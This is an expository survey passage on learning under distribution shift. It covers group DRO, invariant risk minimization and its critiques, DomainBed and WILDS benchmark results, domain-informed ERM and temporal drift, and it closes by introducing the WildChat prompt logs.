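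Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, argue that this is likely in small groups, because a few examples rarely represent a group well. They extend group DRO to cover targets of the form Σ β_g Q_g, where the shares β_g are arbitrary and each Q_g may differ a little from P_g. Every example may move by up to a distance ε_g but must keep its label. They measure distance in the network's last hidden layer instead of in raw pixels, because similar objects should lie close together there. Reweighting the examples within a group would be simpler, but it can't add kinds of examples that are missing from the training data, such as gulls in a group that contains only ducks.

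The distance ε_g is a constant divided by √n_g, so the method lets waterbirds on land move about eight times as far as landbirds on land. The constant also has to be tuned, and at zero the method is ordinary group DRO. Jo and colleagues made new versions of the standard tests by splitting the data differently between training and test, without adding artificial noise. They report that existing robust methods collapsed on these tests while theirs stayed accurate. The guarantee covers only changes smaller than ε_g, so it would not cover gulls that the network places far from every duck it has seen.

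## Domain shift: coloured digits and the search for invariant predictors

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of groups already in the training data. Under domain shift, the learner often has no data from the target domain, but it may have training data from several other domains, with a record of which domain each example came from. Methods for domain shift look for relations that hold in all the training domains, because such relations may also hold in the target domain.

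### Digits in two colours

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a test case for this idea called Coloured MNIST. It uses the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the task is to predict a label that depends on the digit. They prepared each image in three steps:

1. Assign a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the predictor has to guess.
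3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours with a probability that depends on the domain. It is 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.

The flipping and swapping are independent, so a few probabilities describe each domain:

| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Both pooled | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
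| Label matches shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Label matches colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Label matches colour when shape and colour disagree | 57% | 75% | 65% | 4% |

When colour and shape disagree in the pooled training data, colour is more often right, so the rule with the fewest errors ignores shape. This rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test domain.

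The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM behaved much like this rule. Over ten runs, they averaged 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test domain. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% in training, so the networks must also have memorized some of the flipped labels. The same kind of network trained on grey images reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test domain, close to the 75% maximum for predicting from shape alone.

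In the pooled column, colour looks like the same kind of clue as shape, only more accurate. The separate columns show that colour's relation to the label varies between domains, while shape's does not. Giving more weight to one domain would not help, because colour is right 80% to 90% of the time in any mixture of the two. Group DRO with the domains as groups would therefore also rely on colour.

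### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, had already used differences between domains, though their aim was to find causes. Suppose that the domains differ because something acted on the inputs, but nothing acted directly on the label. The distribution of the label given all its direct causes is then the same in every domain. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has two steps:

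1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether the label given that subset has the same distribution in all domains.
2. Report the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

The true set of causes fails its test with probability at most α, the significance level. The method reports only the inputs that all passing subsets share, so whenever the true set passes, every reported input is a true cause. The report is therefore free of false causes with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the domains are. It may miss some causes, and with a single domain it is usually empty, because every relation is trivially stable.

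In an example from Peters and colleagues, the activity of one gene varied more in gene-knockout experiments than in ordinary cells. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

Suppose the coloured digits came with shape and colour as two separate inputs. Colour fails the test because it matches the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. Shape and colour together also fail, because when they disagree, colour matches the label 57% of the time in the first domain and 75% in the second. Shape alone passes, but so does the empty set, because about half of the labels are 1 in both domains. The sets {shape} and {} have no element in common, so the method returns no causes. If 70% of the digits in the second domain were 5 or higher, 60% of the labels there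 would be 1. The empty set would then fail, and the method would return shape.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, separates two conditions in this example. The domains must disturb the relation between the label and its effects, to rule out sets of predictors that contain an effect such as colour. They must also disturb the causes, to rule out sets that omit a cause. If both conditions hold, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the label's direct causes and none of its direct or indirect effects.

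Stability alone therefore does not identify the causes. If the records included pen thickness, which does not affect the label once the shape is known, {shape, pen thickness} would also pass. The direct causes are the unique smallest set that passes.

The guarantee of Peters and colleagues also depends on a test with the right error rate, which is hard to achieve when the relations are not linear. Patel tried several tests that should wrongly reject a stable set 5% of the time. Two natural designs did so 49% and 100% of the time, and even the best test exceeded 5%.

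The method also has to test every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have about a million subsets. For images, the inputs are pixels, and no subset of pixels corresponds to the digit's shape.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a stable representation instead of a stable subset. A representation Φ is any function of the input, such as the output of a network's earlier layers. A classifier w turns the representation into a prediction. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

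minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training domain e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

Here R_e is the risk in domain e. The constraint requires one classifier to be the best in every domain. For the usual losses, this means the average label given the representation is the same in every domain, wherever the domains overlap.

If Φ keeps only colour, the best classifier has 80% confidence in one domain and 90% in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. The confidences also differ if Φ keeps both colour and shape. If Φ keeps only shape, the right confidence is 75% in both domains, which satisfies the constraint. A Φ that keeps nothing also satisfies it, with a confidence of 50%, but has a higher risk, so the minimization selects shape. The loss has to reward correct probabilities, as cross-entropy and squared error do. With the plain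 error rate, following the colour would be the best rule in both training domains and would satisfy the constraint.

The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving another minimization for every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Φ is now the whole predictor and outputs a score. The first term, summed over the domains, is the ordinary ERM objective. In the second term, w is a number that multiplies every score. When a domain's risk has zero slope with respect to w, scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not lower that risk. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty for a nonzero slope.

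Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error. The best colour-only predictor outputs 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. Its losses in the two domains are 0.325 and 0.185, for a total of 0.51. Its slopes are 0.07 and −0.07, because its scores are too large for the first domain and too small for the second. The best shape-only predictor outputs 0.5 or −0.5. Its losses total 0.75 and its slopes are zero. The shape predictor therefore has the lower penalised loss once λ exceeds about 25.

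With this penalty, the networks reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test domain. The test figure overstates the method's performance. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1, but not for ERM, partly by accuracy on the test domain. When Kamath and colleagues drew settings at random and used squared error, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM. But using only the training domains to choose among the trained networks would have selected one that did notably worse in the test domain than always predicting 0.

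Arjovsky and colleagues also connect invariance to causes. They consider all the domains that could arise by changing anything except how the average label depends on its direct causes, while the label's noise stays within limits. They state that a predictor is invariant across all these domains exactly when it uses only the direct causes, and that this predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk. In Coloured MNIST, shape is by construction a cause of the label and colour an effect. The statement concerns all these domains, but a learner sees only a few.

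### How many domains, and how different

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training domains extends to all domains if there are more than d − r + d/r training domains. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent dimensions that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and r = 50, that means more than 52 domains. The domains also have to differ enough, so random halves of one data set would not work. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, but two domains were enough in their experiments with digits.

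In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a linear model with normally distributed features. Some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while others, the unstable features, do not. The researchers showed that, outside of degenerate cases, IRM finds the right predictor if and only if there are more training domains than unstable features.

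An example with two domains and two unstable features, A and B, shows why. Both features have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and their class averages are:

| | Average of A for label 1 / label −1 | Average of B for label 1 / label −1 | Average of A + B for label 1 / label −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 2 / −2 | 1 / −1 | 3 / −3 |
| Training domain 2 | 1 / −1 | 2 / −2 | 3 / −3 |

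Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has exactly the same relation to the label in both domains, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. A classifier based on the sum is wrong 1.7% of the time in training. If the stable feature has averages of 1 and −1, a classifier based on it is wrong 16% of the time, so IRM would select the sum. In a new domain where the averages of A and B both change sign, the classifier based on the sum is wrong 98% of the time. Adding a third training domain, where both features have averages of 1 and −1, would make the sum violate the constraint, because its averages there would be 2 and −2 instead of 3 and −3.

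Images probably have many more unstable features than there are training domains. Coloured MNIST has one unstable feature and two domains, so success there is consistent with the theorem. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two domains with different colour probabilities are enough for this problem, if the constraint holds exactly. They extend this result to a wide class of problems with finitely many inputs, in which a few parameters determine the domain through analytic (very smooth) functions. If the functions are only continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the relation can change direction just outside the range they cover.

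How much the domains differ can matter more than how many there are. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by γ, the largest gap between domains in the average of an unstable feature, given the stable features. If γ is zero, the stable features may be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. For example, if colour matched the label 85% of the time in both training domains, it would be as stable as shape and more accurate, so a model trained with IRM would rely on it.

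When γ is positive and the domains vary in enough directions, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional, in one of their models, to

k(d − k)/(Eγ²),

where k is the number of stable dimensions out of d and E the number of domains. Doubling the number of domains halves the requirement, and doubling γ cuts it to a quarter.

They also construct problems where there are enough data to identify the stable feature, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. Exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm would also solve another problem that they assume is hard. The result depends on that assumption, which they do not derive from an established one. It also concerns worst cases, so typical data sets may be easier.

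### Where the penalty goes wrong

The penalty checks less than the constraint does. Kamath and colleagues found that this can make IRMv1 worse than ERM. They changed the percentages so that shape matches the label 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% of the time in training and 10% in the test domain. With unlimited data and half the squared error as the loss, the results are as follows. The two output columns give the strength of the score in the direction that the shape suggests:

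| Predictor | Output, colour agrees with shape | Output, colour disagrees | Loss, training domain 1 | Loss, training domain 2 | Loss, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only (exact constraint) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, yet its slopes are exactly zero because the errors cancel when added up over all inputs. When colour and shape agree, the average label is 0.95 in the first domain and 0.93 in the second, so an output of 0.96 is too high in both. When they disagree, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so 0.29 is too low in both. Making every score larger would worsen the first error and reduce the second by the same amount. The exact constraint would reject this predictor, because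 under it the classifier can adjust the two outputs separately.

Adding training domains does not help if colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. In experiments with neural networks on this version of the digits, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. Kamath and colleagues suggest that it did not do worse because digit recognition and optimization were imperfect.

Sampling noise causes another problem. Kamath and colleagues took three training domains where the exact version finds the right predictor, then changed the domains' probabilities by at most 0.005, as a finite sample might. The only predictor that still met the condition exactly was "always 0". In practice, λ has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough to tolerate noise, and there is no established way to choose it without data from the target domain.

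For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can look invariant in training and behave like ERM elsewhere. Their construction draws a ball around the typical values of the unstable features in each training domain. The predictor uses only the stable features inside the balls and all the features outside them, as ERM would. With many unstable features, almost all training examples lie inside the balls, so the penalty is close to zero. With 1,000 unstable features and balls whose squared radius is 1.5 times the typical squared distance from the centre, the share outside is at most e^(−31), or about 3 in 10^14. Data from a sufficiently different domain fall almost entirely outside the balls, and if the unstable features have reversed their relation to the label there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

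Kamath and colleagues reply that this example needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the predictor can tell them apart. The construction would not work for the coloured digits, because every shape occurs in both colours in every domain. The theorem also proves only that such a predictor exists and scores well, not that training would find it. But Rosenfeld and colleagues can fairly answer that ERM already does reasonably well when new domains resemble the old ones.

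Some of these faults come from IRMv1 and not from the search for invariance. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" that keeps the average score given the label the same across domains, which resembles the assumption behind label shift. IRM instead keeps the average label given the score the same, which resembles the assumption behind covariate shift. On two versions of the coloured digits, the new method had test risks of 0.64 and 0.29, compared with 0.58 and 0.24 for a predictor built to ignore colour. With the same optimization method, IRMv1 had 0.69, the risk of guessing with 50% confidence, and 0.47. Matching scores within each class works here because the mix of digits within each class is the same in all domains, but it could fail if that mix changed.

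### When unstable features are worth using

An invariant predictor ignores information that could be useful in the target. On the coloured digits, the shape rule is right 75% of the time in every domain, while the colour rule is right as often as colour matches the label. If colour matches 85% of the time in the target, as in the pooled training data, ignoring colour lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. The shape rule is the better choice only if one expects the match to fall below 75%. With labels from the target, one could measure the relation and use colour even if the relation had reversed. In the test domain, predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests is right 90% of the time.

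Invariant predictors can also differ in quality. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and the second has a loss between about 0.455 and 0.50, depending on the domain. If the second has the lower loss in all the training domains, IRM picks it, although the first has a lower worst-case loss.

Someone who already knows which feature is unstable can remove it. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on coloured digits with two colours per label and found no gain over ERM with either of two ways of dividing the data into domains. Converting the images to grey worked perfectly.

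Sometimes every useful feature is unstable in IRM's sense. If one training domain came from before the clinic's outbreak and another from during it, IRM's constraint would rule out fever, because P(ill|fever) doubled. Even a constant prediction would violate it, because the share of ill patients tripled. The label shift correction would still work, because it relies on P(fever|ill), which stayed the same, and adapts the prediction to each domain.

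## Plain training against domain generalization methods: the DomainBed tests

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the coloured digits so that one clue is stable and the other is not. Real photographs aren't designed this way, so the case for invariant predictors depends on whether they also beat ERM on them.

In domain generalization, the learner has labelled data from several domains and none from the target. The usual test leaves one domain out. PACS, for example, contains 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles, measure accuracy on the fourth, repeat this for each style and average the results. ERM pools the training styles and ignores which style each picture came from.

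Many papers reported gains over ERM on such tests, but they used different networks, data sets and ways of choosing settings, so the gains were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a testbed called DomainBed that runs every method under the same conditions. Its first release had nine algorithms, including ERM, and seven image collections. For each algorithm and each left-out domain, DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of a penalty, and repeats the search three times. Testing one algorithm on a four-domain collection therefore requires training at least 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 networks.

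No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average across all the collections. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) reprint scores for four of the collections in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*. On these four, ERM averages 68.9%, IRM 68.5% and group DRO 67.6%. SagNet, which trains the network to ignore image style, is the best of the older methods in their table at 70.2%, 1.3 points ahead of ERM.

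### Choosing settings without the target

In ordinary machine learning, one tries several settings and keeps those with the best accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution. In domain generalization the distribution that matters is the target, and there are no labels from it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings. DomainBed compares three rules:

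- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of the data from each training domain and keeps the settings that do best on it.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains on all but one of the training domains and measures accuracy on the remaining one, for each training domain in turn.
- Test-domain validation keeps the settings that do best on data from the target. This breaks the rules of the task, so researchers call it the oracle.

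The coloured digits show why model selection is difficult. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, so training-domain validation and cross-validation both lead to a network that relies on colour. Only oracle selection, which uses labels from the target domain, leads to one that relies on shape, but anyone who had those labels could train on them.

The first version of the study, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), gives these accuracies for ERM:

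| Collection | What differs between domains | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | How often colour matches the label | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | The angle of the digits | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | The photo collection | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS | The style of picture | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| OfficeHome | The style of picture | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
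| Terra Incognita | The place of the wildlife camera | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet | The style of picture | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

ERM's average changes by 5.1 points depending on the selection rule, about five times the largest lead that any algorithm had over it. Most of the fall under cross-validation comes from the coloured digits. That collection has only three domains, so setting aside the target and a validation domain leaves one for training, and results from training on one domain are a poor guide to results from training on two.

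Tuning a new method with the oracle and comparing it with an ERM tuned on the training domains gives the new method an advantage of about two points. *SAND-mask* (2021), which describes a method that updates only the parameters whose gradients agree across domains, reports nearly the same gap for ERM, with 66.6% when it is tuned on the training domains and 68.7% when it is tuned with the oracle.

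### WILDS: shifts from practice

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects data sets whose shifts arise in real use, unlike the shift from photographs and paintings to cartoons. The data sets include tissue slides from different hospitals, animal photographs from different camera traps, satellite images from different years and regions, and product reviews by different customers. On every data set, ERM did substantially worse outside the training domains than inside them, and existing specialized methods did not close the gap.

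The reviews give an idea of the size of the differences. The task is to predict the number of stars from the text. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people. Besides average accuracy, WILDS reports the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so that a model must also work for people whose ratings are hard to predict. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, quote these results from the official leaderboard:

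| Method | Average accuracy | 10th-percentile reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| CORAL (matches the averages and correlations of features across domains) | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 52.4% |
| LISA (trains on mixtures of pairs of examples) | 70.7% | 54.7% |

Only LISA beats ERM for the 10th-percentile reviewer, by half a point, and it loses 1.3 points on average.

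### Results since 2023

ERM has improved since DomainBed. *ERM++* (2023) starts from DomainBed's training procedure, with 32 images per domain in each step and a check on held-out source data every 300 steps, and tunes more parts of the training. With vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it outperforms the older ERM by 15%. Methods that add something to ERM also do better when they start from this version. A method that beat the 2021 baseline may therefore not beat a better-tuned one.

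The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, matters more than most of the special methods. Cho and colleagues trained plain ERM with a new optimizer that rescales the updates so that no small set of parameters dominates training. Its accuracy averaged 66.9% on five DomainBed collections, compared with 63.3% for the usual optimizer, Adam. Combining the new optimizer with CORAL lowered accuracy on four collections from 72.6% to 71.9%. Baselines vary a good deal, though. ERM with Adam scores 67.6% on OfficeHome in one of their tables, a figure taken from another group's results, and 63.6% in another, where they trained it themselves for 5,000 steps.

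Some special methods do win. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, compare methods on PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, with training-domain validation:

| Network | ERM | Best earlier special method | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.8% | 61.9% | |
| DeiT-S/16 (a small vision transformer) | 61.9% | 64.2% | 66.2% |

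Plain training (ERM) on the transformer matches the best specialized method on the ResNet-50, so comparing algorithms across different networks could make a gain from the network look like a gain from the algorithm. On the same transformer, a method that replaces part of the network with six "experts" beats ERM by 4.3 points. Each expert learns features that are stable across some of the domains instead of all of them.

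On PACS, this architecture scored 89.1% when trained without domain alignment, compared with 86.2% for the plain transformer and 90.9% for the full method. So the architecture accounts for about three of the full method's 4.7-point gain over the plain transformer. Forcing all experts to align all domains lowered the score to 87.1%. The full method takes about 12 times as long to train as ERM on a ResNet-50.

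Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, also report beating ERM, using a method that tries to infer from the data which kind of invariance holds. They froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a small network on top. Their method scored 64.3% to ERM's 62.2% on PACS, 78.7% to 74.3% on VLCS and 59.6% to 56.5% on OfficeHome. When they trained the whole ResNet-18, with photographs as the target, their method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

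This is weak evidence for either side. Photographs are the easiest target for a network pretrained on photographs, so there was little left to gain. But Behnam and Wang used the oracle to choose the strength of their penalty, and ERM has no such penalty to tune. On the coloured digits, their method scored 45.2% against 27.2% for ERM, but guessing between the two labels would score about 50%.

The largest recent test concerns data of several types at once, such as video with sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight special methods on six data sets. They tuned everything by training-domain validation and trained a further set of networks on the target itself to show how much accuracy was possible. Two of the special methods, MBCD and MOOSA, show how the rankings change:

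| Task (average over target domains) | ERM | MBCD | MOOSA | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 69.1% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 62.3% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

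Dong and colleagues conclude that special methods offer only marginal gains over ERM and that none wins consistently. Their second conclusion fits the table, since MBCD is the best of all methods on the kitchen videos and the worst on the motors. The first understates the gains from MOOSA, which has a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten of their comparisons with several source domains, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one type of signal from another, and does not rely on making features the same across domains.

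### How much pretraining explains

Pretraining on large image collections can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Zhu and colleagues froze the largest version of CLIP, a model pretrained on web images and their captions, and used ERM to train a linear classifier on its features. This reached 98.6% accuracy on PACS, the same as a leading method designed for CLIP. DomainBed's ERM with a ResNet-50 reached 85.7%.

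Dong and colleagues tested CLIP without training it on the source domains. On actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon figures, it scored 91.1%, about 20 points above the best method they trained and close to the 92.8% of networks trained on the target domain.

However, images from the web include plenty of sketches and cartoons, so CLIP has probably seen these domains already. A high score may therefore show that pretraining covered the target domain, not that the model can handle a new one. The advantage disappears where the web has less relevant data. On the kitchen videos, filmed from the wearer's point of view, the best pretrained model scored 39.7% without training on the source, against 59.8% for ERM. Pretrained models of this kind also cannot process a motor's vibration signals. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, even the change from a ResNet-50 to the transformer lowered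 ERM's accuracy on one collection, the wildlife camera images of Terra Incognita, from 47.2% to 42.0%.

So pretraining explains much of the gain on collections of picture styles and far less on specialized data.

### Why pooling is hard to beat

The first explanation is that the domains in the benchmarks do not conflict. A giraffe is labeled a giraffe in both photographs and sketches, so one classifier can be optimal in every domain. Zhu and colleagues call this a universal Bayes classifier, where a Bayes classifier is the rule with the lowest possible error. If one exists, it is also optimal for the pooled data, and knowing the domain cannot lower the error further.

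The explanation is incomplete, because a rule may exist without ERM finding it. In Behnam and Wang's test with a frozen network, ERM had an accuracy of 93.2% when the target was photographs and 37.6% when it was sketches. Training on three styles may not be enough to learn a rule that works on a fourth. The explanation does show why methods that look for conflicts between domains gain little here. Galstyan (2022) notes in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that most of these methods do beat ERM on toy problems such as the coloured digits, which are designed to contain such a conflict.

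Enforcing invariance can also reduce accuracy. Each added domain is another constraint, and a feature that is useful in only five of six domains is not invariant. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best achievable value of an objective that rewards informative features and penalizes differences between domains cannot rise as domains are added. They tested this on rotated and coloured digits, keeping the total number of training images constant. As the number of domains grew, CORAL's accuracy rose and then fell, ending 2.6 points below its peak with the weakest penalty and 7.9 points below with the strongest.

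Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give a third explanation, hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the label. If that variable's distribution differs between domains, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once, and the relations that an invariant predictor needs may not exist.

Suppose a hidden quantity U is 0, 1 and 2 in three training domains. In each domain, the input X varies around U with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the label is Y = X − 2U. Within every domain, the slope of Y against X is 1. But the domain averages of Y are 0, −1 and −2, so a line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of −0.45. In a new domain with U = 3, this line predicts about −1.9 on average, but the true average is −3.

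Plain ERM fails here if X is the only input, and Reddy and colleagues saw IRM and group DRO fail similarly. Adding an input Z that tracks U helps, even if Z has no effect on the label. If Z tracks U perfectly, ERM learns Y = X − 2Z, which is also right in the new domain. If Z tracks U only roughly, the average label given X and Z still differs between domains, so IRM's constraint would rule out using both as they are, but ERM can still use them. The average of X in each domain can replace Z, and it requires only unlabelled inputs from the target.

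Confounding therefore favours ERM when the data include many informative inputs, as tables often do. Reddy and colleagues cite a comparison on 16 tabular data sets in which models that used all the inputs did better than models restricted to likely causes of the label, both inside and outside the training domains. The variable for English skills in the comparison of California with Puerto Rico probably worked this way too.

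### When the domain should be an input

Pooling loses its advantage under concept shift, when the right answer for the same input depends on the domain. In Zhu and colleagues' main example, five people rated a sentence about old people's appearance. Two found it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each person is a domain, no single rating can be right for all of them.

The proposed alternative, domain-informed ERM, minimizes the same average loss but gives the predictor a description m of the domain as well as the input x. The description could be the rater's age, a phrase such as "a pencil sketch", or a set of unlabelled inputs from the domain.

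Suppose two groups of raters are equally common. Raters in the first group call a certain comment offensive with probability 0.9, and those in the second with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.55, so the best single prediction for both groups is "offensive", with an error of 45%. A predictor that takes the group as an input predicts "offensive" for the first and "not offensive" for the second, and its error is (10% + 20%)/2, or 15%.

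The general proof follows the same steps. A predictor that receives m can ignore it, so the best informed predictor is at least as accurate as the best pooled one. Where they disagree, the informed predictor gives the most probable label for that domain and the pooled one gives a less probable label, so the pooled predictor's chance of being correct is lower by at least the margin, which is the difference between the two highest label probabilities. Here the two disagree only about the second group, which contains half the raters and has a margin of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the pooled predictor's overall accuracy is 0.30 lower.

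Zhu and colleagues also prove a simpler bound. Let γ be the smallest margin, and let ε be the probability that two domain descriptions, drawn at random for the same input, call for different answers. The best pooled error is then higher than the best informed error by at least

γε/2.

In the example, γ is 0.6 and ε is 0.5, so the bound is 0.15, half the actual difference.

The proof compares the best possible predictors and assumes the new domain comes from the same population of domains as the training ones. A learner must still find out how the answers depend on m, which takes many domains. With three training styles, it could hardly learn what the words "a pencil sketch" imply about the answers.

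Zhu and colleagues tested domain-informed ERM on three tasks:

| Task | Does P(Y given X) differ between domains? | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment ratings, with the rater's profile | Strongly | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Stars in Amazon reviews, with 20 other reviews by the same person | Somewhat | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, with the style in words, small DINOv2 network | Hardly | 87.6% | 89.0% |
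| PACS, with the style in words, large DINOv2 network | Hardly | 96.1% | 96.3% |

The order of the first two tasks fits the theory, but the jump to 90.5% is surprisingly large. Profile facts such as a person's age and the region where they grew up seem unlikely to explain nearly every disagreement. A detailed profile might also identify an individual, so if some people rated both the training and the test sentences, the network could have learned their personal habits, which would not help with new raters. The small gain for Amazon reviews is a more conservative estimate of what unlabelled text can add.

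On PACS, one classifier suits all styles, so in theory the description cannot lower the best possible error. The 1.4-point gain with the small network comes from that network's limits, and it nearly disappears with the large one.

### What the benchmarks reward

Zhu and colleagues argue that because one classifier works for every style in the popular image collections, researchers came to treat information about the domain as a nuisance that the predictor should ignore. The 2011 paper that first formulated domain generalization, by contrast, used this information. It analysed blood cells by flow cytometry, and its predictor adapted to a new domain using that domain's unlabelled measurements. Such a method can show almost no advantage on PACS, one of the popular image collections.

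Dong and colleagues criticize the reliance on accuracy with clean inputs. In their test with video and sound of humans, animals and cartoon figures, blurring the video lowered the methods' accuracy by 8 to 13 points. SimMMDG, which separates features common to video and sound from those specific to each, fell from second place to seventh. Removing the video altogether lowered accuracy by 36 to 44 points. CMRF, another domain generalization method, was slightly more accurate than ERM but had the worst scores of all nine methods for distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones.

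## Temporal shift: how prompts to language models change

Any picture style in PACS can serve as the target because the styles have no natural order. Dates are ordered, and we always train a predictor on past data and use it on future data. Let P_t(X,Y) be the joint distribution at time t. A temporal shift has occurred between times t and u if P_t differs from P_u. The source is a mixture of the distributions up to some time s, and the target is a mixture of later ones.

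### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

| Pattern | Distribution at time t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A before time s, B from then on | The opening of an electricity market |
| Gradual | (1 − f_t)A + f_t B, with f_t rising from 0 to 1 | Chip cards replacing older bank cards |
| Recurring | The same as at time t − m, for some period m | Flights on weekdays and weekends |

The first and last examples come from Webb, Lee and colleagues, in *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*. In their data, the electricity price in Victoria, Australia, was constant until 2 May 1997, when a trial of a national market began, and varied from then on. In their airline data, the mix of flights changed most from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but the first week as a whole hardly differed from the second.

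The card example comes from *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015). New kinds of fraud become more common as customers receive the new cards, until every customer has one. Names vary here too. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "gradual" only for mixtures like the one in the table and calls a single distribution that evolves continuously "incremental".

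Webb, Hyde and colleagues also distinguish the size of a change from the length of its path. Suppose 27% of the clinic's patients have fever one October, 41% in January and 27% the next October. Comparing only the two Octobers gives a distance of zero, but the path length is 0.28, because the share rises by 0.14 and then falls by 0.14.

### A year of logged prompts

A prompt is the message a user sends to a language model. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded. Between April 2023 and May 2024 it collected about a million conversations, along with dates, approximate locations and scrambled internet addresses.

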